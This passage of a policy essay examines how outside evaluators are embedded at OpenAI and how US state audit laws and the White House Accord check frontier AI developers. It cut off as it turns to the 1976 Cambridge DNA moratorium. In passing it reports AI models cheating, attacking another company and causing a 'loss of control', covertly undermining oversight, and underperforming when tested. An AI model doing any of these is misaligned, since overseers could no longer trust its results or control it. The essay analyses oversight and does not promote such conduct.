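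That argument applies better to deciding what to do about a model than to judging what it can do. Whether a model can help a beginner make a virus does not depend on the state of trade talks, and the EU already requires its members to have data-protection authorities that are independent of their governments. Benifei has asked for the AI Office to have "operational independence", along with more money and technical staff. The EU could provide this independence without creating a new agency by letting the office rule on a model's capabilities and publish its reasons, while the commissioners decide whether to restrict the model. They could still choose leniency for the sake of a trade deal, but the office's finding would already be public.

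## Outside evaluators working inside OpenAI

The European Commission can order a developer to open its models to outside experts, but OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to give some of them access voluntarily. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, meaning outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access to its internal models, data and staff. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would match this. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Altman as promising "employee-like access".

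Outside evaluators have often seen a model only in the last days before its release, as SecureBio did with Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that some of them argue that testing this late misses behaviour that appears during training or while the company's own staff are using the model. The model behind the Hugging Face attack, for example, was unreleased.

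### What the evaluators asked for

Six days after the pledges, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter. They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and three senior people at Transluce. The letter asks all frontier companies to embed evaluators, on at least five conditions:

1. The evaluator is independent. The company does not own or govern it, has no other significant business with it, and never makes payment depend on what it finds. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses its conflicts of interest.
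2. The company takes in several organisations with expertise in different dangers, and lets them say where they disagree with each other and with its staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, their findings and the terms they worked under, and can talk to the company's board without a filter. The company may redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, through a process with a time limit.
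4. The company does not retaliate over an unflattering finding, for instance with a lawsuit, and the evaluator's funding is arranged so that it would survive one.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff.

The fifth condition is more precise than Altman's phrase. Many employees of a large company see very little of its secret work, so "employee-like" could mean almost any level of access. A senior risk assessor has to see whatever the assessment requires.

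The fourth is the hardest for a company to meet by itself. If OpenAI pays an evaluator, OpenAI can decline to renew the contract, whatever it promises about the current one. It would be more convincing if several companies or a government paid into a fund and someone else chose the recipients.

None of the conditions gives evaluators a say in whether a model is released. The signatories asked for the means to investigate and report findings, and they described embedding evaluators as a complement to wider public oversight.

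### The summer pilot

METR and Redwood Research had already tried the arrangement at OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August 2026. CNA reports that each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several new weaknesses in the company's internal safeguards.

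It is a good sign that two people could do this in three weeks, at a company with far more staff who knew the system better. OpenAI said the findings had helped it and that it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it uses, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. They assessed the safeguards as they stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding them, so some findings may have been out of date when they became public in October.

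OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The agreement let OpenAI redact sensitive information from the summary and barred METR and Redwood from independently disclosing the redactions. This is worse than a visible redaction because readers may not know that anything is missing. The two organisations accepted these terms for a first attempt and said they expected more openness in later ones.

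A separate investigation that summer into the Hugging Face attack showed that access is of limited use without enough time. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit initially had two days at OpenAI, later extended to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Even with full access, embedded evaluators who have only a week may have to rely on the kind of system they are investigating.

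### The four agreements of November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Paid by OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|---|
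| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected public and unreleased models, training data and records, approved staff | Yes |
| Goodfire | Watch models' internal workings during training, and help to correct unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Yes |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning that its own tests missed | Saved versions of the model, its recorded behaviour and the monitoring records for that run | No |
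| Transluce | Judge whether OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour are good enough | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety cases | No |

Apollo Research has the largest announced team, with six people inside OpenAI for four months. The team will study subversion, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes as a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff used them, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last claim supports the others because a clean result on the second and third would be much less reassuring if a model could plan subversion without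 leaving traces in its reasoning.

METR can choose what to look for and how, but only within a single training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than what METR had proposed in October. METR wrote then, as quoted by Mother Jones, that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying the same questions would have. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in outline on a second assessment, which would test whether the company's monitoring systems can recognise bad behaviour.

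Over six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will read raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, from several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more access as they go, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

OpenAI said in its announcement that the programme's first assessments concentrate on alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and on safeguards. These are not dangerous-capability evaluations in the strict sense, because nobody in the programme is measuring how much a model helps a beginner with a pathogen. The findings could still affect a determination. A low score in biology means little if the model detects that it is being tested and underperforms, and a ruling that safeguards are sufficient depends on whether the monitoring works.

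### From a remark to a published finding

The rules on conversations and redactions decide how much of what evaluators learn will reach the public. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a monitoring system was switched off for a week while staff were using a new model. (The case is invented.)

1. OpenAI has a list of employees whom Apollo may talk to. If the engineer is not on it, the researcher must bring OpenAI in before the conversation turns to anything of substance, though Apollo can ask to add people.
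2. Apollo cannot publish the remark by itself. It needs either an attestation, which is a formal statement from OpenAI confirming the point, or its own proof, for instance from monitoring records.
3. OpenAI may withhold the records if sharing them is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property. It has agreed not to hide information merely because it is unfavourable.
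4. If Apollo does prove the point, OpenAI may ask it to take confidential evidence out of the report. Apollo can still publish its conclusion and explain how the redaction affects a reader's ability to check it.
5. If OpenAI refuses to give an attestation, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's account of the rules on attestations and redactions. Attestations make sense because a remark over lunch may be mistaken and a formal statement puts the company on record. But to ask for one, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it has heard, and OpenAI may be able to work out who said it.

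OpenAI also has a legal reason to be careful about such statements. California sued the company in the week of the announcement, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". An attestation that a monitor had failed might become evidence in that case. The right to report a refusal may therefore be the more useful part of the rule.

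Transluce has published how disputes with OpenAI over access or redactions will be handled. They go first to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. If that is not enough, Transluce can go to the committee directly, and the committee will receive Transluce's findings without redactions. OpenAI has said more generally that the committee will see full reports and can talk to the assessors.

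This may be the most valuable part of the programme. The committee can halt a release, but it has had to rely on the company for evidence. It will now have an outside source, at least on the questions OpenAI has agreed to let evaluators study.

### How the terms compare with the conditions and the pledge

| Forum's condition | Under the November agreements |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluators | Clearest for METR and Transluce, which take no fee, and weakest for Goodfire |
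| Several organisations covering the main dangers | Four organisations, all working on alignment and safeguards |
| Openness, and a direct line to the board | A direct line to the board committee, but Transluce's redactions can cover any "non-public information" |
| Protection from retaliation, and secure funding | Transluce's published terms include neither |
| The access of a senior risk assessor | Not met |

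Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Altman had promised almost exactly the kind of access that Transluce says it lacks. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told WXPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

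In its defence, OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said they were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company also presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz notes that it did not mention Altman's pledge, and takes this as a sign that OpenAI is retreating from that stronger promise to the weaker commitments in the Accord. He also thinks people should be glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to choose four credible organisations and give them real problems to study.

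That judgement seems right. OpenAI has not kept Altman's pledge, but the terms are better than its earlier ones. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from OpenAI's contracts with outside testers. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval to publish and had to keep the contract terms confidential. A year later, Transluce has editorial control of its report, subject to redactions and the ban on results from internal-only models. It will also say publicly what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI a reason to refuse less.

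Some of the limits are also easier to defend than others. CNA reports that AI companies worry evaluators could carry secrets to a rival, which is a reasonable fear when evaluators may visit several developers in a year. OpenAI could fairly want to restrict access to Slack, which contains legal advice, personnel matters and customers' data along with anything about safety. The list of approved employees is harder to justify. In the summer pilot, OpenAI dealt with much of the risk of leaks by escorting the researchers and keeping their devices in the building. Choosing which staff an evaluator may question adds less to security and makes it easier to keep the evaluator away from employees who disagree.

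Transluce's case shows how little bargaining power evaluators have. Its chief executive, chief scientist and head of governance all signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity, and eight weeks later Transluce announced terms that fall short of it. They may well have been right to accept, because a first visit can lead to a better second one, and Transluce and OpenAI intend a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027. But an evaluator that insisted on all five conditions would probably not have gained access, and OpenAI could have chosen another.

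### Money, selection, publication and future jobs

It is more useful to ask separately about each way a developer could influence an evaluator's results than to treat independence as a single property, as people often do. METR takes no fee from OpenAI but can study only what OpenAI has agreed to, while Goodfire takes a fee and has been promised deep access.

Money is the most familiar conflict of interest. OpenAI pays Apollo and Goodfire, while METR and Transluce take no fee but may accept credits for computing or for the use of OpenAI's models, according to Infobae. In 2025 OpenAI said that it offered payment to all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that it never made payment depend on results. That rule stops a company from buying a particular finding, but an evaluator may still worry that the company will give the next contract to someone else. Credits create less of a conflict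 because evaluators can't spend them on salaries, though losing them would still hurt a group that relies on free access to run its experiments.

Commercial interests can also lead an evaluator to overstate risks. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes Watcher, a product it sells to firms that want to monitor and control AI agents that write code. A report that such agents often misbehave would be good advertising for Watcher. Apollo's interest in the subject predates the product and extends beyond it, and building monitors should help its staff to judge OpenAI's. Still, Apollo's readers ought to know about the product, and under the Forum's first condition it would matter whether OpenAI was a customer.

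Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve the models, so Goodfire would be both helping to fix a model and assessing it. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that its founders care about more than money, but assessing a possible buyer independently is awkward. The work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but it should not count for much as an outside check.

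OpenAI chose all four organisations, and each Transluce employee who comes in needs its approval. It can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Some screening is unavoidable for people handling secret models, but a company could also use it to keep out a persistent critic. METR had recently published an unwelcome account of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, so OpenAI evidently did not choose only friendly evaluators. The arrangement would be more independent if the board committee chose the evaluators, or if it followed the Commission's procedure, in which the authority appoints the experts and the developer may object.

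The most important restriction on publication is that Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, and so was GPT-6.1 Astra when OpenAI shelved it. If Transluce found similar misbehaviour in an internal model, it could tell the committee but not the public. OpenAI has a fair interest in keeping unreleased products secret from competitors, but it could delay publication instead of banning it, or let evaluators describe the behaviour without identifying the model.

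OpenAI's 2025 contracts had a similar effect because they treated the output of non-public models as confidential. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR also saw several developers' most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning, and let each developer approve which non-public information METR could disclose. The gap between what evaluators see and what they can publish therefore predates the embedded programme, and it will widen if access improves while the publication rules stay the same.

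Evaluators are also potential OpenAI employees. There are few places to work on frontier AI, and a researcher who hopes to join OpenAI next year has a reason not to embarrass it this year. OpenAI's protocols include disclosures of conflicts and cooling-off periods, during which a person may not take certain jobs. A cooling-off period can be meant to keep secrets from a rival or to keep evaluators from softening a report in the hope of a job. The second purpose matters more for independence, but a rule written only for the first might bar an evaluator from joining Anthropic while leaving OpenAI free to hire the same person.

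Long cooling-off periods would also make the work less attractive, and few people can do it. The European Union accepted a similar trade-off when it allowed former OpenAI employees onto its scientific panel but required members to publish their interests. Six months or a year without a job offer from the assessed company seems a modest restriction for someone who has just written a public judgement of it.

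### The October dismissals

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. WXPR reports that the three later said they feared OpenAI was going back on its promise of embedded evaluators. When the company announced the November agreements, Korbak called Altman's pledge "just an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. In his view, embedded auditing works only if the auditors have an employee's access, and not if the company hires them for a specific job.

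OpenAI's account of the programme is different. It describes the agreements as a first phase and says that it means to deepen them.

Korbak knew the arrangements from the inside, so his opinion on access is worth having, and the published terms support it. But he was dismissed and may have a grievance, and neither his complaint nor the order of events shows that OpenAI dismissed anyone for helping evaluators.

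The dismissals could still make the evaluators' work harder, whatever the reason for them. An evaluator who has a few weeks to understand a huge system depends on staff to say where to look. Von Arx says that employees "help you find your blind spots". Employees who have seen a colleague in that role lose his job may answer only the questions they are asked. OpenAI could reduce this fear by promising in writing that nobody will suffer for speaking candidly to an evaluator, and by letting the board committee hear complaints.

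### How Anthropic's arrangements stand

Anthropic made its pledge first, promising to have evaluators with employee-level access. Its Responsible Scaling Policy does not yet include that promise, since the current version took effect in July. The policy provides for occasional outside reviews, which are much less than a permanent presence inside the company.

The best evidence of what deep access can achieve, however, comes from Anthropic. METR's October estimate of the pace of progress there cast doubt on Anthropic's September ruling, and it depended on internal evidence that tests of a released model could not have supplied.

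The ruling did not change, however, and the company did not have to reconsider it. METR had done about as well as an outside evaluator can, and its work made an existing disagreement better informed.

### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

A study from Harvard's Belfer Center suggests that they seldom do so in a way that outsiders can confirm. For *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a credible hazard under the companies' own safety policies, and 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

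They then searched for a specific and proportionate response by the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding. For 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 per cent, they found none. The team found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

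The 86 per cent figure may overstate the share of findings that companies ignored. A developer may fix a flaw without announcing it, to avoid showing attackers where to look, or may announce the fix without crediting the finder. The UK AI Security Institute says that companies try to repair the weaknesses its staff report. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, they would have responded to 102 of the 179, or 57 per cent, instead of 14 per cent. Nobody outside the companies knows which figure is closer to the truth. Casper had also signed the Forum's letter, so he was not neutral about whether evaluators need a stronger position, although the team set its criteria for significant risk in advance.

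The study establishes that the public usually cannot tell whether an evaluation changed anything. The summer pilot at OpenAI has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the public summary is too general for anyone to check the repairs.

Casper and his colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. OpenAI has used a version of the response procedure. Before it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible to estimate what an attacker could do with the released model. It then asked outside assessors to review the method. OpenAI says it changed the method after their comments, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and explained why it did not adopt the others.

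That procedure left the decision with OpenAI but made the advice harder to ignore. OpenAI could easily extend it to embedded evaluators. The company could promise to answer each significant finding in writing within 30 days, explain what it had changed or why it had changed nothing, and let the evaluator check any fix. Where details would help an attacker, it could give the full answer to the board committee and publish a short one.

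### Advisers, not judges

Embedded evaluators do part of the testing and a little of the reviewing. They do not set OpenAI's thresholds, determine whether a model has crossed one, or decide what to do if it has. If METR reported serious misbehaviour in the largest training run, OpenAI's leadership could study the report and carry on. METR could not overrule that decision, though the Safety and Security Committee could.

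Giving the four organisations a veto would be the wrong way to fix this. OpenAI chose them, agreed the questions and pays two of them, so their approval would look more independent than it was. As with the British institute, a veto would also mean that evaluators judged their own tests and that companies were less open with them.

The evaluators' advice would have more influence if it arrived before the decision it concerned. Transluce's six weeks run into January, and it will publish only about models that customers already have. Infobae reports that in the 2027 follow-up, Transluce plans to study how OpenAI uses its safety test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. This would be the programme's first direct study of how the company makes those decisions. Transluce and OpenAI have not settled the details.

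## Auditors under US state laws and the White House Accord

OpenAI could have refused access to all four groups of evaluators. Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year starting in 2028, and six companies have told the White House that they will hire one by the end of 2026. An auditor checks whether a developer follows its own stated rules or the law, but doesn't judge what a model can do, so a company could pass an audit while selling a dangerous model.

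### An audit is not a determination

In the Astra case, deciding whether the model had reached Critical was a determination that required judgement about its attacks on hardened systems. An audit could establish whether OpenAI halted development until it had specified the necessary safeguards, as its framework requires. The auditor could check this from dates, training records and the wording of the framework, without the expertise to judge an attack on a browser.

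A company can follow every required procedure and still misjudge a model's danger. If OpenAI had run every required test, held every required meeting and then wrongly ruled that Astra was below Critical, a compliance audit would have found nothing wrong. If it had skipped a meeting and ruled correctly, the audit would have found a breach but no danger.

Some outsiders go further and assess whether the evidence supports a ruling. METR did this when it said that Anthropic's report on automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion. This kind of review comes close to making the ruling again and requires the same expertise.

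A compliance audit is only as strict as the rules it checks. When Anthropic made its promise to pause depend on its rivals, it left auditors fewer possible breaches to report.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act: publish a framework and follow it

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires no outside audit or determination. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), its main duties fall on companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's figure. The legislature defined the catastrophe it wants to prevent as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage, through a weapon, an AI system acting without human oversight or a model that evades control. But each developer translates that definition into capability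 thresholds and judges its own models against them.

The developer must publish its framework and follow it. Breaking a safety policy used to harm only a company's reputation, but in California it is now unlawful. The developer must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a model, though it seems to be lawful to use none. It can change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

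Only the state's attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company covered, far less than the European Union can demand. The law also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that followed its framework and made an honest, reasonable mistake about what its model could do would probably not have broken the law.

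New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is very similar to California's law. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes a common template for the California, New York and Illinois laws. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), finds that the three differ mainly in Illinois's rules on audits. Like California, New York leaves the developer to judge the results of its evaluations and does not require it to hire an auditor.

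### What the first year of SB 53 has shown

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report on putting SB 53 into practice, is named after the law's approach. Because companies hold most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own risk management and publish the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The report calls this a critical first step and says California must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Basic choices also remain open, including how detailed a framework has to be and which companies the rules should cover.

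So far, California has limited means of checking developers' results. Its Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, and the attorney general can hear from whistleblowers, but SB 53 gives neither the right to test a model. If a developer's summary says that a model fell below a threshold, the state has little to compare it with.

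The report also says the government should receive enough information about serious incidents, but SB 53 may not ensure this, as the Hugging Face attack illustrates. The law makes developers report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, some thefts of a model's weights, and deception that a model uses to subvert its own developer's controls and that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The attack hurt nobody, as far as is publicly known, and its victim was another company, so OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it to California.

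From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature a yearly summary of incidents, which will provide more evidence. By the same date, the state's technology department must recommend whether to change the definitions of the models and companies covered. Few people can do this work, and they change employers. Of the people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report, one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, one Anthropic and one OpenAI.

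### Three laws about auditors

California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026. Illinois had passed one that spring, by 52 votes to 5 in its Senate and 110 to 0 in its House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

| | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | No | No | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer, if it wants one | Whoever orders the audit | The developer |
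| Qualifications | Expertise that a state agency has recognised | Registration from 2029, and a team with the necessary skills | Qualified and independent |
| Pay | Market rates, never dependent on the result | "Reasonable compensation" from the developer is allowed | The developer hires the auditor, who may have no financial interest in it |
| Who receives the report? | The law does not say | The developer | The public (with redactions), the emergency agency and the attorney general |
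| What follows a bad report? | Either side can use it in a lawsuit | Nothing automatic | The attorney general can pursue any breach of the law |

AB 1405 governs the conduct of auditors, but only when they audit the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. A group that measures how much a model helps beginners in biology would not have to register for that work. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must give the state its procedures, any certifications it holds and a description of its services in no more than 500 words, but it does not have to pass an exam. The state's website must say that registration is not an endorsement. The register is therefore much weaker than a licence, although the state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules.

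The rules on independence are stricter than those on competence. Auditors may not assess their own work, which would rule out an arrangement like Goodfire's at OpenAI. They also may not audit any part of a company that they were responsible for during the previous year, or look for a job with the company during the audit. Earlier versions of the bill barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final text does not, so an auditor could begin job talks with the company within days of signing a report. The agency that runs the register can add professional standards, so it could restore the restriction.

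Licensed accountants and their firms can satisfy the independence rules more easily than other auditors, by following their own profession's standards. The state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. These firms know how to check whether a company did what it promised, but few are likely to have staff who can judge whether a virology test was hard enough, though the profession's rules require competence as well as independence.

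SB 813 addresses that second kind of skill by requiring a state agency to publish, by 2028, criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not oblige anyone to use them. The incentive is legal protection, because a court hearing a claim that a model caused harm must treat an audit as relevant, though not conclusive. Developers therefore have a reason to commission an audit when they expect a good result, and can skip it otherwise. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, presents the bill as the first framework of its kind in the country. But even these specialists would only advise, so a developer told that its model posed a catastrophic risk could still release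 it if it was willing to defend that choice in court.

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires the audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, write that the developer retains a third party to check its compliance each year. According to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft, the auditor checks compliance with the developer's framework, and a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), sees a shift from documents that companies write about themselves to independent verification. That is right about compliance, but the developer still writes the framework and judges its own models.

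The Illinois attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, would presumably use a bad audit report as evidence. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are trivial for the largest developers, so embarrassment and the risk of private lawsuits over actual harm may matter more.

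The timetables fit together poorly, because Illinois will need auditors a year before California's register has to open. Cities in both states also cannot fill the gaps with their own rules, because Illinois reserves the regulation of AI to the state and California's SB 53 overrides local rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risks.

### What six companies promised the White House

The White House Accord of 29 September is a two-page promise by Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

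1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that repairs happen.

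CNA reports that the companies agreed at the 3 December meeting to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They are also to announce by that date how they will put the controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance.

The auditors will therefore start work a month before the standards are due. They could help write the standards in that time, but they would then be auditing their own work, which AB 1405 forbids for the audits it covers. The board committees may also meet before any auditor has had time to find anything.

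According to Mascellino, the Accord provides for an auditor to assess the company's controls, but not for anyone outside the company to assess the model. It sets no capability threshold and gives no one the power to stop a release. If the controls correctly showed that a model could help build a weapon, the auditor could rate them highly and the company could still sell the model.

Several words are also undefined. "Auditor or evaluator" could mean an accounting firm that reads procedures or a group like METR that tests models, and OpenAI might argue that METR's work on a single training run is enough. "Independent" is also undefined for the board committee, so a director whom Anthropic's co-founders elected could count as independent merely because he or she doesn't work there. The terms don't specify who outside the company sees the audit, what qualifications the auditor needs or what happens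 if the company rejects a finding.

The Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, though the text says it may make sense to turn the measures into law one day. SB 53 might still give the Accord some force, because if a company falsely claimed to have working controls and a clean audit, California could treat that as a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

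### Levels of assurance

A company can be called "audited" whether auditors spent a week reading documents it picked or several months inside its systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such audits apart. At higher levels, the conclusion depends less on trusting what the company says.

| Level | What the auditor can rely on | Recommendation |
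|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly what the company provides, as in the best audits of today | Baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, fewer of the company's own statements, and a view of risks across the whole company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out any deception that would matter | Not yet feasible |

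A company might say, for example, that no model in training reached the internet last year. At AAL-1, an auditor might read the incident log the company provides. At AAL-2, it might also pull network records and interview the engineers who ran the training. It could rule out a separate, undisclosed cluster of computers only at AAL-4. The Accord doesn't specify a level, so two signatories could both announce a clean audit after very different examinations.

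Under the proposal, auditors would do more than check compliance. They would examine how a company makes its safety decisions, choose their own measures and verify the company's claims, including any claim that a model is below the threshold. They would in effect review that determination, though the company would still decide what to do about it. Brundage and colleagues also want a finding to lapse once the assumptions behind it no longer hold. Yearly audits like those in Illinois are poorly suited to this, because a model can change within weeks, as Claude Mythos Preview did. A better schedule would keep the yearly audit and add a review after each major release or serious incident.

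Staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations helped write the proposal, and these organisations would probably get more work if governments adopted it. These staff also know better than most how little an outsider can learn from selected documents.

### Auditors paid by those they audit

An auditor whose client can replace it has a reason to be lenient. Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor expects $8 million in future fees from a developer and that a harsh report would bring a 50 per cent chance of losing them. The expected cost of a harsh report is then $4 million. Suppose also that the auditor would lose $20 million of other business if it were exposed for writing a lenient report. Financially, the auditor does better with a lenient report unless the chance of exposure is above 4/20, or 20 per cent.

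A lenient audit is unlikely to be exposed if only the developer receives the report, as AB 1405 permits. Exposure is more likely if the report is published and the attorney general gets a copy, as in Illinois. SB 813 bans tying an auditor's pay to the result, but a developer that dislikes the result could still replace the auditor the next year. Few companies are large enough to be covered by these laws, so each would be an important client.

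Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry in either direction. Standard terms of engagement would keep companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American listed companies. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. In the example, this would make exposure more likely and its consequences more serious.

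Developers would still pay for their own audits. The paper says that people should urgently explore other ways of paying, but none of its eight recommended next steps would change who pays. The first step is for companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent checks on the quality of audits.

Someone other than the developer could choose the auditor. A harsh report would then put little of the auditor's future income at risk, so even a small chance of exposure would keep the auditor honest. Illinois already charges large developers fees under SB 315 and could collect the cost of a state-appointed auditor the same way. The state would need to know which auditors are good, and a developer might be less open with an auditor it had not picked. Letting the developer object to a particular auditor, as the European Commission does with its experts, would partly address these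 problems.

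## Elected bodies: Cambridge City Council in 1976 and lawmakers on AI today

State legislators wrote the audit laws but left developers to judge their own models. In 1976 the elected city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further with a different technology. It halted a class of experiments at Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked a board of residents whether the work was safe enough, and turned the board's answer into law.

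### The plan for a laboratory at Harvard

Recombinant DNA research combines DNA from different organisms, often inside a bacterium. In 1974 leading researchers agreed to suspend this work until they understood the hazards better. Supporters hoped for cheaper insulin, crops that could make their own fertiliser and new knowledge about cancer, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA There Is Time to Think* (1976). The main fear was that an altered organism might escape and spread disease.

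Harvard wanted to renovate a laboratory for some of the riskier experiments, and members of its biology faculty raised concerns. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who according to Cambridge Day (2026) loathed Harvard, learned of the plan from a newspaper. *From Controversy to Cure* recounts that at a council hearing on 23 June he asked, "Do scientists ever exercise poor judgment?" When asked whether the risk was zero, the scientists answered with probabilities, which did little to reassure the audience.

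On the day of that hearing, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds medical research, released safety guidelines for the field. The guidelines sorted experiments by hazard and matched each to a level of physical containment, with P4 the strictest. The dispute in Cambridge was mainly about P3.

Vellucci wanted a two-year halt. On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and later extended it by three months. The researchers complied, which some residents took as a sign that the work must be dangerous.

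### A board without geneticists

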